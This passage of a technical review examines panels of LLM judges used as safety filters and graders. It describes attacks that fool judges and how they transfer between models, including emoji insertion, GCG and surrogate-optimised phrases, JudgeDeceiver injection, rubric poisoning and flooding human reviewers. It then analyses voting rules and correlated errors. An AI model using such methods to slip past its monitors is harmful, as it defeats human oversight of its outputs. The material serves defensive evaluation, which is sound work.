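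Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study by Wei and colleagues that compared two attacks on safety judges. GCG strings optimised on one judge failed on the others. The second attack has the answering model put emojis into its own harmful response, which breaks words into unfamiliar fragments. It generalised better because it exploited a weakness common to the judges. It reduced detection by 12% on average across ten judges, but its effect was very uneven. With one type of jailbreak, the share of responses that the judge ShieldLM flagged as unsafe fell from 71.9% to 3.5%.

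### Surrogate attacks on judges

Raina and colleagues were the first to apply the surrogate approach to general-purpose AI judges. Their surrogate was FlanT5-xl, the small model whose scores they inflated with a four-word phrase. They built their phrases one word at a time, keeping whichever English word raised the average score most, and used at most 40 sample texts. They then added the phrases to texts judged by Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5.

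Transfer varied with what the judge was scoring. Phrases aimed at the score for how well a chatbot reply continued the conversation worked on nearly every judge. Phrases aimed at overall quality were less effective on the more capable judges, and transfer was mixed when the judges scored summaries. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases than to longer ones. Raina and colleagues suggest that the extra words may have exploited peculiarities of the surrogate. If so, searching for too long can weaken an attack on the real target even while the attack improves on the surrogate.

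Al Masoud and colleagues summarise this experiment as showing that the phrases made larger judges consistently assign maximum scores to any text. That is true of only some combinations of judge and criterion. The main experiments also optimised phrases only on FlanT5-xl, so there is no success rate for phrases optimised directly on the larger judges to compare with. They tested transfer only for attacks on judges that give scores, so they provide no evidence about transfer between judges that compare two answers.

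The phrases read unnaturally, which could help a defender detect them. Raina and colleagues tried to do this using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Their detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. Half of the test texts contained an attack, so a detector that flagged every text would score 0.67. In the weakest case, the detector came close to flagging everything. It caught 99% of the attacks, but only 54% of the texts it flagged contained one.

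A later comparison suggests that phrases of this type do little against some newer judges. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues used the universal attack as a baseline against Command R+, a larger model from Cohere. The attack raised the average score of answers from three models by only about 0.1 on a ten-point scale, for example from 7.29 to 7.41. The phrases may have failed to transfer, or this judge may resist such phrases even when an attacker tunes them on it. Only a direct search for phrases on Command R+ could show which explanation is right.

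### The reported transfer of JudgeDeceiver

Al Masoud and colleagues report that JudgeDeceiver attacks optimised on Llama-3-8B succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. These rates are far above any that Maloyan and Namiot found. If the reported rates are correct, a free 8-billion-parameter model would be an excellent stand-in for a commercial judge when developing an attack.

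The transfer rates attributed to JudgeDeceiver are hard to trace. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack in March 2024, a few weeks before Meta released Llama 3. The first version of the paper tests two judges, Mistral-7B and OpenChat-3.5, but optimises the attack on the same judge it then attacks, so it contains no transfer test. The abstract of the March 2025 revision mentions further case studies and defences but gives no transfer rates. Al Masoud and colleagues' own summary table lists the commercial judges only as "implicit". The figures may come from one of the revisions, but without a described set-up they should not be used to decide which judges to use.

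The first version does show how much a direct search can gain. The attacker submits one answer and wants the judge to prefer it to rival answers that the attacker can't see. Shi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write stand-ins for the rivals, then searched for a 20-token addition that made the judge choose the attacker's answer wherever it appeared among the candidates. When they tested the modified answer against answers from other models, it won 91% and 93% of the time on Mistral-7B, depending on the question set, and 89% and 88% on OpenChat-3.5. Adding a handwritten sentence praising the answer won only about 20% of the time on Mistral-7B and about 10% on OpenChat-3.5.

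An attack like this has to work against new rival answers before anyone can ask whether it works on new judges, and even its success against new rivals has limits. On one question, an addition optimised with four answers in the list won 98% of the time when the judge saw four answers but only 79% when the same judge saw five, with nothing else changed. A transfer test should therefore keep the judge's task and prompt fixed when it changes the model, or the tester will not know which change caused the attack to fail. A second test can then vary the prompt as well, since the judges in a real panel may have different instructions.

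### Why attacks carry over between models

Angell and colleagues tried to predict when a jailbreak would transfer. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, which gives 380 ordered pairs of models. Each model received the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten responses to every prompt, and an automated grader scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was.

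A jailbreak's strength on a model is defined as the average of the ten scores. Its success is measured by the highest of the ten, because an attacker needs only one good response. A prompt that works once in ten tries can therefore count as a success but has low strength.

They measured the similarity of two models without using any harmful text. Each model read 10,000 ordinary requests, and the researchers recorded its internal representation of each request, meaning the list of numbers that a layer about four fifths of the way through the model had computed. For every request, they found the 100 others whose representations were closest to it. Linking each request to its 100 neighbours gives a graph $G_f$ for one model and $G_{f'}$ for the other, and the similarity is

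$$m(f, f') = \frac{|G_f \cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f \cup G_{f'}|}$$

The measure is the number of links the two graphs share, divided by the number that appear in either. It equals 1 if every request has the same neighbours in both models. If 50 of each request's 100 neighbours are the same, it is 50/150, or about 0.33. Because the measure uses only the neighbours, it can compare models whose internal representations have different sizes.

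A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another, and predicted it better when the two models were more similar. AUROC measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the second model (the target) had been stronger on the first (the source) than a randomly chosen one that failed on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so dissimilarity did not guarantee protection. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

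AUROC can be high even when the transfer rate is low, for example if a target resists nearly all jailbreaks and the few that succeed are the strongest on the source model. The prompts in this part of the study were also a fixed collection that nobody had developed on the source model. The correlation concerns what the transfer table calls shared weaknesses, meaning that similar models tend to fail on the same prompts. It doesn't yet show that searching for attacks on one model produces attacks that work on another.

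Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more similar through distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and, to preserve the student's safety training, on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests. The teacher never received a harmful request or a jailbreak.

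The researchers trained a student model to imitate a teacher from a different family, and did this for three pairs. The largest rise in similarity, from 0.28 to 0.42, came from training Qwen-2.5 14B to imitate Gemma-2 27B. This means the two models went from agreeing on about 44 of 100 neighbours to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher as training went on. This held for the fixed collection of jailbreaks and for new attacks that the researchers optimised on the students with GCG. The GCG result is evidence that the gains from optimising an attack on one model can transfer to another, and that an attacker can increase how much transfers.

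The experiment establishes that training a student to imitate a target model makes the student a better surrogate for it, but is less conclusive about why. Similarity between the two models jumped early in training and then levelled off, and the transfer curves did not follow it exactly. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. Distillation also changes a model's style and habits, which might affect transfer separately. Training a student on a third model's answers would help show how much of the effect depends on copying the target itself.

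All of these targets were chatbots deciding whether to answer. A judge decides whether to approve a text, so its mistakes may depend on other features of the text and on its grading instructions. Similar judges may plausibly share weaknesses for the same reason, but that needs to be tested on judges.

Angell and colleagues also warn that weak graders inflate transfer rates. In their trials, such graders often counted a harmless response as a successful jailbreak because the target had not refused. A confused or rambling answer would then count as transfer.

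### Choosing the judges

A sensible first step is to avoid combining closely related judges, such as two sizes or versions of the same model, or a model and another trained on its outputs. Maloyan and Namiot also recommend mixing architectures, partly because mixed committees did better in their tests. But whether two models come from different companies is only a rough guide to how different they are. If the weights are available, a developer can compute the neighbour measure from ordinary texts in the system's own domain. This is impossible for a judge whose interface returns only verdicts, and even judges with low similarity may share a weakness, so the developer needs the transfer table in either case.

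If results for chatbots carry over to judges, a weak attack, which only just changes judge A's verdict, is less likely to work on judge B than a strong one, which changes it decisively every time. In that case, a tester who stops each search at the first success will tend to underestimate transfer. It is better to continue the search, try the attack on A several times, and report transfer separately for weak and strong attacks. Testing the attack on B at intervals during the search would also show whether it has begun to overfit to A, as Raina and colleagues suspected of their longer phrases.

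Different models can still fail together if they share instructions. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ding and colleagues in which an attacker could edit only the judge's rubric, the written criteria for scoring. Small edits reduced the judge's accuracy on the targeted judgements of harmlessness by up to 27.9% without lowering its performance on a standard benchmark. The biased rubrics also misled other judges, including Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3, which come from three companies. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics as better than the originals. A panel that sends one rubric to every judge therefore has a single point of failure, whatever models it uses. Giving each judge separately written instructions might reduce this risk, but those instructions would need their own tests, since a badly worded prompt can weaken a judge considerably.

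Keeping a judge's weights secret gives limited protection against attacks developed on a surrogate. The distillation experiment needed only the target's answers to harmless requests, which a company watching for suspicious queries would have no obvious reason to block. A judge that returns written explanations to its users gives an attacker similar material to train on. A bare verdict reveals less, but it may still be enough to train a surrogate. Developers can test this by training a surrogate on whatever their judge returns to outsiders, optimising attacks on that surrogate, and adding it to the transfer table as another source model.

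## Choosing how the judges' verdicts are combined

A panel needs a rule for combining several verdicts into one decision. The rule determines how many judges an attacker has to fool, and how many judges have to wrongly flag a harmless request before the system refuses it. Against the same seven judges, the same attack can succeed most of the time under one rule and almost never under another.

### Votes and vetoes

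Suppose a text passes if at least $m$ of $N$ judges approve it, and an attack fools each judge with probability $p$. If the judges' errors are independent, the attack passes with probability

$$P = \sum_{i=m}^{N} \binom{N}{i} p^i (1-p)^{N-i}$$

If judges err independently, an attack that fools each one 30% of the time fools a majority of three 21.6% of the time. The chance that it fools two particular judges but not the third is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 6.3%. There are three such pairs, which gives 18.9%, and the attack fools all three judges another 2.7% of the time. With seven judges, the same attack fools a majority only 12.6% of the time.

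The usual argument for panels, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) explains, is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows. If each is wrong more than half the time, it becomes less accurate. Judges that assess 95% of ordinary texts correctly may assess only 40% of an attacker's texts correctly. If an attack fools each of seven independent judges 60% of the time, it gets past a majority of them 71% of the time, so the panel does worse than a single judge.

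The table compares rules for seven independent judges. The last column assumes that each judge wrongly rejects 5% of harmless texts.

| Rule | Judges an attacker must fool | Attack passes if it fools each judge 30% of the time | Attack passes if it fools each judge 60% of the time | Harmless texts not approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| Majority | 4 | 12.6% | 71% | 0.02% |
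| Five approvals | 5 | 2.9% | 42% | 0.4% |
| All must approve | 7 | 0.02% | 2.8% | 30% |
| A person decides if the judges disagree | 7, or the person | 0.02% plus the person's errors | 2.8% plus the person's errors | 30% go to the person |

Taking the median of the judges' scores works like a majority vote. If a text passes when the median reaches a pass mark, a panel with an odd number of judges passes it exactly when more than half of them score it at or above that mark.

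Some limits hold even though real judges are not independent. If every judge must approve a text, an attack can't succeed more often than it does against the most resistant judge. Under the same rule, seven judges that each wrongly reject 5% of harmless texts will together wrongly reject between 5% and 35%. A majority vote doesn't limit attacks in this way, because an attacker can ignore the strongest judges and concentrate on the weakest four. No voting rule of this kind stops a text that every judge approves.

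### Voting on ordinary mistakes

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared voting rules on 14 judges with no attacker present. The judges checked feedback that AI models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, as one would expect when most judges make the same kind of mistake.

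Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised the share of invalid feedback rejected to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. An attacker would then have to win over 11 judges instead of 8. But even without an attack, 69% of the invalid feedback still got through. Jain and colleagues used human labels to find that four was the best threshold, so a developer who wants to copy the rule needs labelled examples to set the threshold and new ones to test it.

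A rule also has to deal with missing verdicts. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs were unusable, often because the format was wrong. A missing verdict doesn't count as an objection under the four-objection rule, but it counts against the text under a rule that requires ten approvals. Jain and colleagues preferred the first rule because most of their feedback was valid. In a safety filter, that choice would let an attacker neutralise a judge by making it produce garbled output, without needing its approval. Counting missing verdicts as rejections prevents this but adds false refusals.

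*Vibe Coding on Trial* tested a unanimity rule on 492 database queries, using every possible panel drawn from six judges. The best single judges' acceptance rate was just under 40 percentage points higher for correct queries than for wrong ones. The best pairs and triples did slightly better, accepting nearly all the correct queries, but they could still accept more than half of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. Panels that included weaker models tended to do worse than others of the same size, so adding a judge does not always improve a panel, even when its verdict must be unanimous.

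### The main experiment with panels under attack

Maloyan and Namiot tested panels against the attacks they had run on single judges. They took the majority verdict and the median score, and required at least 60% agreement. Across four types of attack, the attacks succeeded 15.3% to 26.8% of the time against five judges from mixed model families and 10.2% to 19.3% of the time against seven. The strongest attack, the genetic search, had succeeded 43% to 74% of the time against single judges. They conclude that panels of five to seven diverse models give strong protection.

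One can check this by calculating what independent voting would have produced. The calculation for five judges uses the success rate against each one, and the paper reports two rates that could serve. The attack success rate counts attacks that move a score by at least two points or change a verdict. The other rate counts only changed verdicts. The table gives the prediction from each rate for three of the attacks.

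| Attack | Predicted from success rates | Predicted from verdict changes | Reported for five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 49% | 15% | 18.7% |
| Instruction disguised by misleading context | 55% | 19% | 22.5% |
| Genetic search | 66% | 25–29% | 26.8% |

The prediction for the genetic search is a range because we know only approximately how often the search changed the verdicts of one judge, Llama 3.2. Maloyan and Namiot report that the search changed more verdicts than any other attack on every model, and that its highest rate was 53.7%. The plain instruction changed 43.2% of Llama's verdicts, so the search must have changed between 43.2% and 53.7% of them.

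The panel results are close to the predictions from verdict changes and far below those from success rates. For the genetic search, the success rates can't be reconciled with the panel result if both measure the same thing. The individual rates add up to an average of 2.93 of the five judges fooled per text. If the search fooled the panel on 26.8% of texts, that average could be at most 2.80, with all five judges fooled on those texts and two on every other text. An average of 2.93 means that a majority vote would be fooled on at least 31% of texts, however the judges' errors are related.

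The panel results therefore probably use a stricter criterion for success than the individual results. Taking the median may explain part of the gap. If five judges give scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and an attack raises the three lowest by two points each, the median rises by only one point, so the attack succeeds against three judges but not against the panel. Loss of effectiveness in transfer can't explain the whole gap, because the plain instruction was not tuned to any judge and shows a similar gap.

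If the panel results count changed verdicts, they are roughly what independent voting would give, with no sign of an extra benefit from mixing architectures. The panel of five also did no better than its best member, Claude 3 Opus. The genetic search changed 26.8% of the panel's verdicts and 24.1% of Claude 3 Opus's. However, Maloyan and Namiot introduce the verdict-change rates as results for successful attacks. If the rates are shares of only those attacks, independent voting predicts about 7% to 8% for the genetic search, and the panel's rate was more than three times as high.

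The results for seven judges are harder to check because the paper gives individual results for only five models. An appendix lists settings for Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, presumably the other two judges, but doesn't show how vulnerable they were.

The 60% rule is also stricter for seven judges than for five. Three votes out of five are exactly 60%, but four out of seven are only 57%, so a panel of seven needs five votes. The drop from 26.8% to 19.3% therefore reflects both the extra judges and the stricter rule. If the search changed each judge's verdict 38% of the time, the average for the five known judges, and the judges voted independently, it would change the verdict of a seven-judge panel roughly 25% of the time if four votes were enough and 8% if five were needed. The reported 19.3% is closer to 25%. Maloyan and Namiot may not have applied the rule as they describe it, the two extra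 models may have been weak, or the judges may have tended to fail together.

### Who the attack was aimed at

The attacker in Maloyan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, does not appear to have searched for texts that would fool the panel as a whole. The genetic search targets a single model and scores each candidate text by its effect on that model, without using the panel's combined verdict. It tests 50 candidates in each of 20 generations, for a total of 1,000 queries per attack.

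The result therefore applies to attacks developed on one judge and then tried on a panel. An attacker who can query the panel could keep the candidates that win the most votes and ignore judges whose votes aren't needed. In the panel of five, the three most vulnerable judges, the two Gemma models and Llama, form a majority.

The thesis repeats the earlier paper's results for five and seven judges and gives 39.4% for three. It doesn't add a new panel experiment, but its margins of error are roughly 6 percentage points instead of 3, so the difference between five and seven judges could be due to chance.

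Maloyan also qualifies the earlier paper's finding that mixed panels were significantly more robust than panels of one architecture, calling the evidence preliminary and leaving the size of the effect to a separate study. He also concedes that the jury theorem can't explain the results. If a judge's accuracy under attack is one minus the attack success rate, it is 0.26 for the smaller Gemma and 0.42 for Llama, both below the one half that the theorem requires. Only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus exceed it, at 0.54 and 0.57.

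Maloyan's alternative explanation is that judges with different architectures make less correlated errors. That could bring the panel closer to independent voting, but the genetic search would still succeed against independent voting 66% of the time if the individual success rates are the right measure. The panel could do better than that only if judges were more likely to resist an attack when the others failed, and there is no direct evidence that they were.

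The choice of baseline also makes the panels look better. The thesis reports a reduction of 47 to 55 percentage points, measured from the 73.8% attack success rate against the smaller Gemma, the most vulnerable judge. Measured from the 42.9% rate against Claude 3 Opus, the reduction is 16 to 24 points. A developer choosing between a panel and its best member needs the second comparison, as well as the rate at which each wrongly rejects honest submissions, which the panel results don't include.

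### Averaging scores

When judges give scores, taking the mean lets a few extreme scores override the rest. Suppose seven judges would each give a bad text 2 out of 10, and the pass mark is 4. An attacker who gets two judges to give 10 raises the mean to 4.3, and the text passes. With a median, the attacker needs four judges. Taking the mean also lets a few mistaken low scores cause false refusals. If all seven judges would give a harmless text 8 and the pass mark is 6, two mistaken scores of zero would get it refused.

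Acharya and colleagues analyse this using a standard model from robust statistics, in which each judge usually gives an honest score but sometimes a corrupted one. Suppose one of $N$ judges is corrupted with probability $\alpha$, and its corrupted scores average $\mu$ when the true score is $y$. The mean then shifts on average by

$$\frac{\alpha(\mu - y)}{N}$$

Adding judges makes the shift smaller, but a more extreme $\mu$ makes it larger again. If scores are unbounded, one corrupted judge can therefore move the mean by any amount, whatever the panel's size. If the system forces every score into a range from 0 to 10, one judge in seven can move the mean by at most about 1.4 points. That may still decide a close case, but enforcing the range is a simple defence that every panel should have.

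Acharya and colleagues' RoPoLL method replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When each judge gives only one score, this is the ordinary median. The difference matters when each judge rates several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Suppose the true ratings are 2.5 and 2.5 out of 5, and a corrupted judge gives 0 and 5. Each rating is possible on its own, but the pair is far from the other judges' pairs. The geometric median gives this pair less weight because it measures distance across both qualities together.

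The calculation starts from the mean. It weights each judge by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate, computes a new weighted average, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This takes microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time needed to run the judges.

The guarantee is easiest to understand for a single text. Suppose that at least a share $1-a$ of the judges are within a distance $r$ of the true score, where $a$ is less than one half. The geometric median is then within

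$$\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{1-2a}} \times r$$

of the true score, whatever the other judges do. If five of seven judges are within one point, the combined score is within 1.09 points, even if an attacker fully controls the other two. The bound grows without limit as $a$ approaches one half. A panel of three can therefore tolerate one corrupted judge but not two.

If most of the judges share a fault, their wrong scores form the main cluster and the honest judges look like outliers. No way of combining the scores can fix this without further information, because a corrupted majority can give exactly the scores that honest judges would give to a better text. The model also assumes that honest judges are right on average. If every judge slightly overrates confident writing, so will both the mean and the median.

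The limit of one half applies to the share of judges fooled by each text, which can exceed half on some texts even when the average across texts is lower. If an attack fools each of three judges independently 30% of the time, it fools at least two of them on 21.6% of texts, and a majority vote fails on exactly those texts. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, the genetic search succeeded against the five judges 59% of the time on average, so RoPoLL's guarantee would not cover it.

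Acharya and colleagues also bound the probability that the guarantee holds for a random text, but for small panels this bound is weak. With three independent judges, the formula promises at most 31%. For correlated judges it becomes

$$1 - \frac{1}{\beta^2 N_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\beta$ is a margin that has to be below one half and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of judges, meaning how many independent judges the panel is worth. They estimate that a panel of three is worth about 1.5. Since $\beta^2$ is less than a quarter, the result is negative, and the bound promises nothing. Acharya and colleagues describe it as non-trivial, but at the correlations they measured it would stay negative for a panel of any size.

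RoPoLL often helped in experiments. Acharya and colleagues had 13 open-weight judges score answers from three public datasets, then replaced some of the scores with corrupted ones. With 30% of the scores replaced by random extremes, a panel of three small judges had a typical error of 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the mean. A single much larger judge under the same corruption had an error of 1.55. With no corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and usually about 1% higher. The two methods differed little when the corrupted scores were instead all zeros, or were inverted.

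The most dramatic result came when corruption produced scores far outside the 0-to-4 scale. The mean's error reached 4,951, while the geometric median's reached only 9.2. An error of 9.2 is still too large to be useful on that scale, and limiting scores to the allowed range would have beaten both methods.

The experimenters produced all of this corruption by changing scores directly at a chosen rate, not by writing texts to fool the judges. A real attacker looks for texts on which most judges fail together. RoPoLL is a good defence against a judge that crashes, returns nonsense or has an unusual bias, but for a safety filter whose judges answer yes or no, it reduces to a majority vote.

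Larger panels may not reduce ordinary bias much either. Acharya and colleagues found that errors levelled off at about three judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that adding judges beyond three reduced bias only slightly.

### Sending disagreements to a person

When judges disagree about a text, a system can send it to a person instead of settling the matter by vote. Close votes are a sensible place to look for errors. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel of seven judges rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close, compared with 7.5% otherwise. It accepted 53.6% of incorrect programs when the vote was close, compared with 39.1% otherwise. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes a tool that already reports a similar signal. It combines scores by mean or median and treats a wide spread as a sign that the assessment is contested.

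If any disagreement among the judges sends a text to a human reviewer, an attacker has to fool either every judge or the reviewer. With seven independent judges, an attack that fools each one 60% of the time passes without review 2.8% of the time. If reviewers miss one harmful text in ten, the attack's overall success rate rises to about 12.5%.

Sending disagreements to a person takes up reviewers' time. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of harmless texts, 30% of all harmless texts go to a person. Ignoring a single dissenting judge cuts this to 4.4%, but raises the chance that the attack gets through without review from 2.8% to 15.9%. Actual judges can disagree much more often than this. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used seven safety judges as graders, and two of them had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.033, which means their agreement was barely better than chance. The paper kept only the responses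 that either no judge or at least five judges called harmful. Discarding the others is reasonable when building a dataset, but a live system has to handle every text.

Developers should also check that their agreement threshold can trigger a review. Maloyan describes a procedure that flags a text for manual review if agreement among the judges falls below a set threshold, since disagreement may indicate manipulation. With the 60% threshold from the earlier experiment and yes-or-no verdicts, a panel of three or five never triggers a review, because the majority always has at least two of three votes or three of five. On a panel of seven, only a four-to-three split does. The procedure also returns the majority verdict when it flags a text, so the review doesn't protect a system that acts on the verdict before anyone has looked.

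Agreement doesn't prove that a text is safe, either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that unanimous verdicts were much weaker evidence than they appeared, because the judges shared many of their errors. An attack that works on every judge produces no disagreement, so it never reaches a reviewer.

Attackers can also deliberately make judges disagree, as entrants did in the Kaggle contest described earlier, "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All". Maloyan and Namiot describe the winning entry as a run of rare words followed by an explicit instruction about the score. Only some judges obeyed such instructions.

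Requiring every judge's approval makes it hardest for an attacker to get a text accepted but easiest to get one rejected. A text like this fails under that rule if the attacker wants it to pass. But someone who wants another person's text rejected could hide an instruction in material that the text quotes, and would then need to influence only one judge. Under majority rule with seven judges, they would need to influence four.

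Attackers can also overload the reviewers by deliberately making the judges disagree. Suppose a service handles 10,000 harmless texts a day, ignores single dissents, and has enough staff to review 1,000 texts. Ordinary mistakes by independent judges produce about 440 reviews, so an attacker who submits another 600 texts that split the panel gives the staff more than they can review. If the service approves unreviewed texts, the attacker can then get harmful ones through, and if it refuses them, it also blocks harmless users. Limiting how many reviews one account can trigger makes this attack harder, although an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit.

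## Measuring how far the judges fail together

An attack that fools each of seven judges 30% of the time fools a majority of them 12.6% of the time if the judges err independently, meaning a mistake by one judge makes a mistake by another no more likely. This calculation multiplies the judges' individual error rates, so it underestimates how often several fail at once if some texts are hard for all of them.

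For two judges the correction is exact, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out. Suppose the judges wrongly accept harmful texts at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same texts. The probability that both accept a harmful text is

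$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two judges each accept 30% of harmful texts and $r$ is 0.39, both accept the same harmful text 17% of the time, compared with 9% for independent judges.

### The effective number of judges

For a larger panel, one can ask how many independent judges would carry as much information. Give each of $k$ judges an error score, 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct verdict. Suppose every judge's score has the same variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ now be the mean correlation over all pairs. The share of judges that err on a text is the average of the $k$ scores, and its variance is

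$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)r\right]$$

The average of $n$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Leslie Kish used this formula for survey samples in 1965. If $r$ is 0, the $k$ judges count as $k$ independent judges, and if $r$ is 1, they count as one. As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/r$. Nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391 count as $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or 2.18, independent judges, and adding more judges with the same mean correlation cannot raise that number above about 2.6.

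The effective number measures how much the vote share varies from text to text, not how often the majority is wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel whose judges are all affected by a common cause grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that the cause leaves each judge more likely to be wrong than right. If the cause never does this, a large enough panel still reaches the right answer, even with a low effective number.

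### Nine judges worth about two

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven families as judges. Two were from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In two of the three datasets, the judge decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as the right answer.

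The judges' errors will correlate somewhat because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli's independence baseline accounts for this by measuring how often each judge confuses one label with another, separately for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. A simulation then draws each judge's vote independently at those rates, 10,000 times per item, and takes the majority vote.

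| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge | Predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the panel fell 22 points short of the baseline, and shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall (13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three). All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was no better than its best member on MNLI and clearly worse on the other two datasets. Kohli used the right answers to identify the best judge, but a developer could do much the same with a few hundred labelled texts.

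On the 319 MNLI items where all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. A system that skips human review whenever its judges are unanimous would have missed errors on one in eleven of these items.

More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid-Skene, an established method that estimates each judge's error rates without using the correct answers, lowered it to 70.7%. Across the three datasets and a fourth dataset of preference judgements, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the baseline. Choosing weights to cancel correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on the preference dataset but made the AlphaNLI panel worse. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the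 randomness of the output left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

The official answer was often debatable, which may explain some of the shared errors. Kohli deliberately took a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and on 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half the annotators had chosen the official label. But ambiguity is not the main cause, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

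### Other panels

A larger panel at Amazon had a similar effective number of independent judges but did beat its best judge. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) combined seven model families with three prompts to make 21 judges. The judges checked whether product descriptions supported a stated attribute, such as a colour, for 12,726 products. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.53 within families, 0.34 across families and 0.36 overall, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The majority vote was right 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best judge.

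Part of that lead may come from the reference labels. The researchers started from machine-made labels and sent a case to an expert only if the panel's majority contradicted the label. They accepted the other 89% without review, so a mistake that the panel shared with the label generator counted as correct. This favours the panel and could hide some of its correlated errors. An audit of 400 accepted cases found 12 mistakes, none of them among 100 unanimous cases, which suggests that the effect is small. The task also had fairly objective answers, which may make it less likely that most judges err together. The effective number alone doesn't show whether the panel is better than its best member, so a developer has to compare the two on labelled texts.

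Adding more judges to a task like Kohli's barely changed the effective number. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports effective numbers of 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 for 32 models on samples from the same three datasets. A somewhat different panel of 32 classified online comments as toxic or not, which is closer to what a safety filter does, and had an effective number of 1.68. Other definitions of effective size, which compare the judges with the full spread of human opinion, gave values between 1.5 and 6.5. Published effective numbers are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

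Language models also make correlated errors outside judging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had neither in common. Developers who replace weak judges with strong ones may therefore get a panel whose remaining mistakes overlap more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one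 of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Why an attacker can do better than the correlation suggests

All of these correlations come from texts that nobody wrote to fool the judges. An attacker searches for texts that make the judges fail together, even if such texts are rare in ordinary use, so the effective number can make a panel look more resistant than it is.

Suppose an attack fools each judge on 30% of texts. On 10% of texts, it exploits a weakness that all the judges share and fools every one of them. On the other 90%, it fools each judge independently 22.2% of the time, since $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.222 = 0.3$. The table shows how often the attack gets past a majority.

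| Number of judges | All errors independent | 10 points from a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
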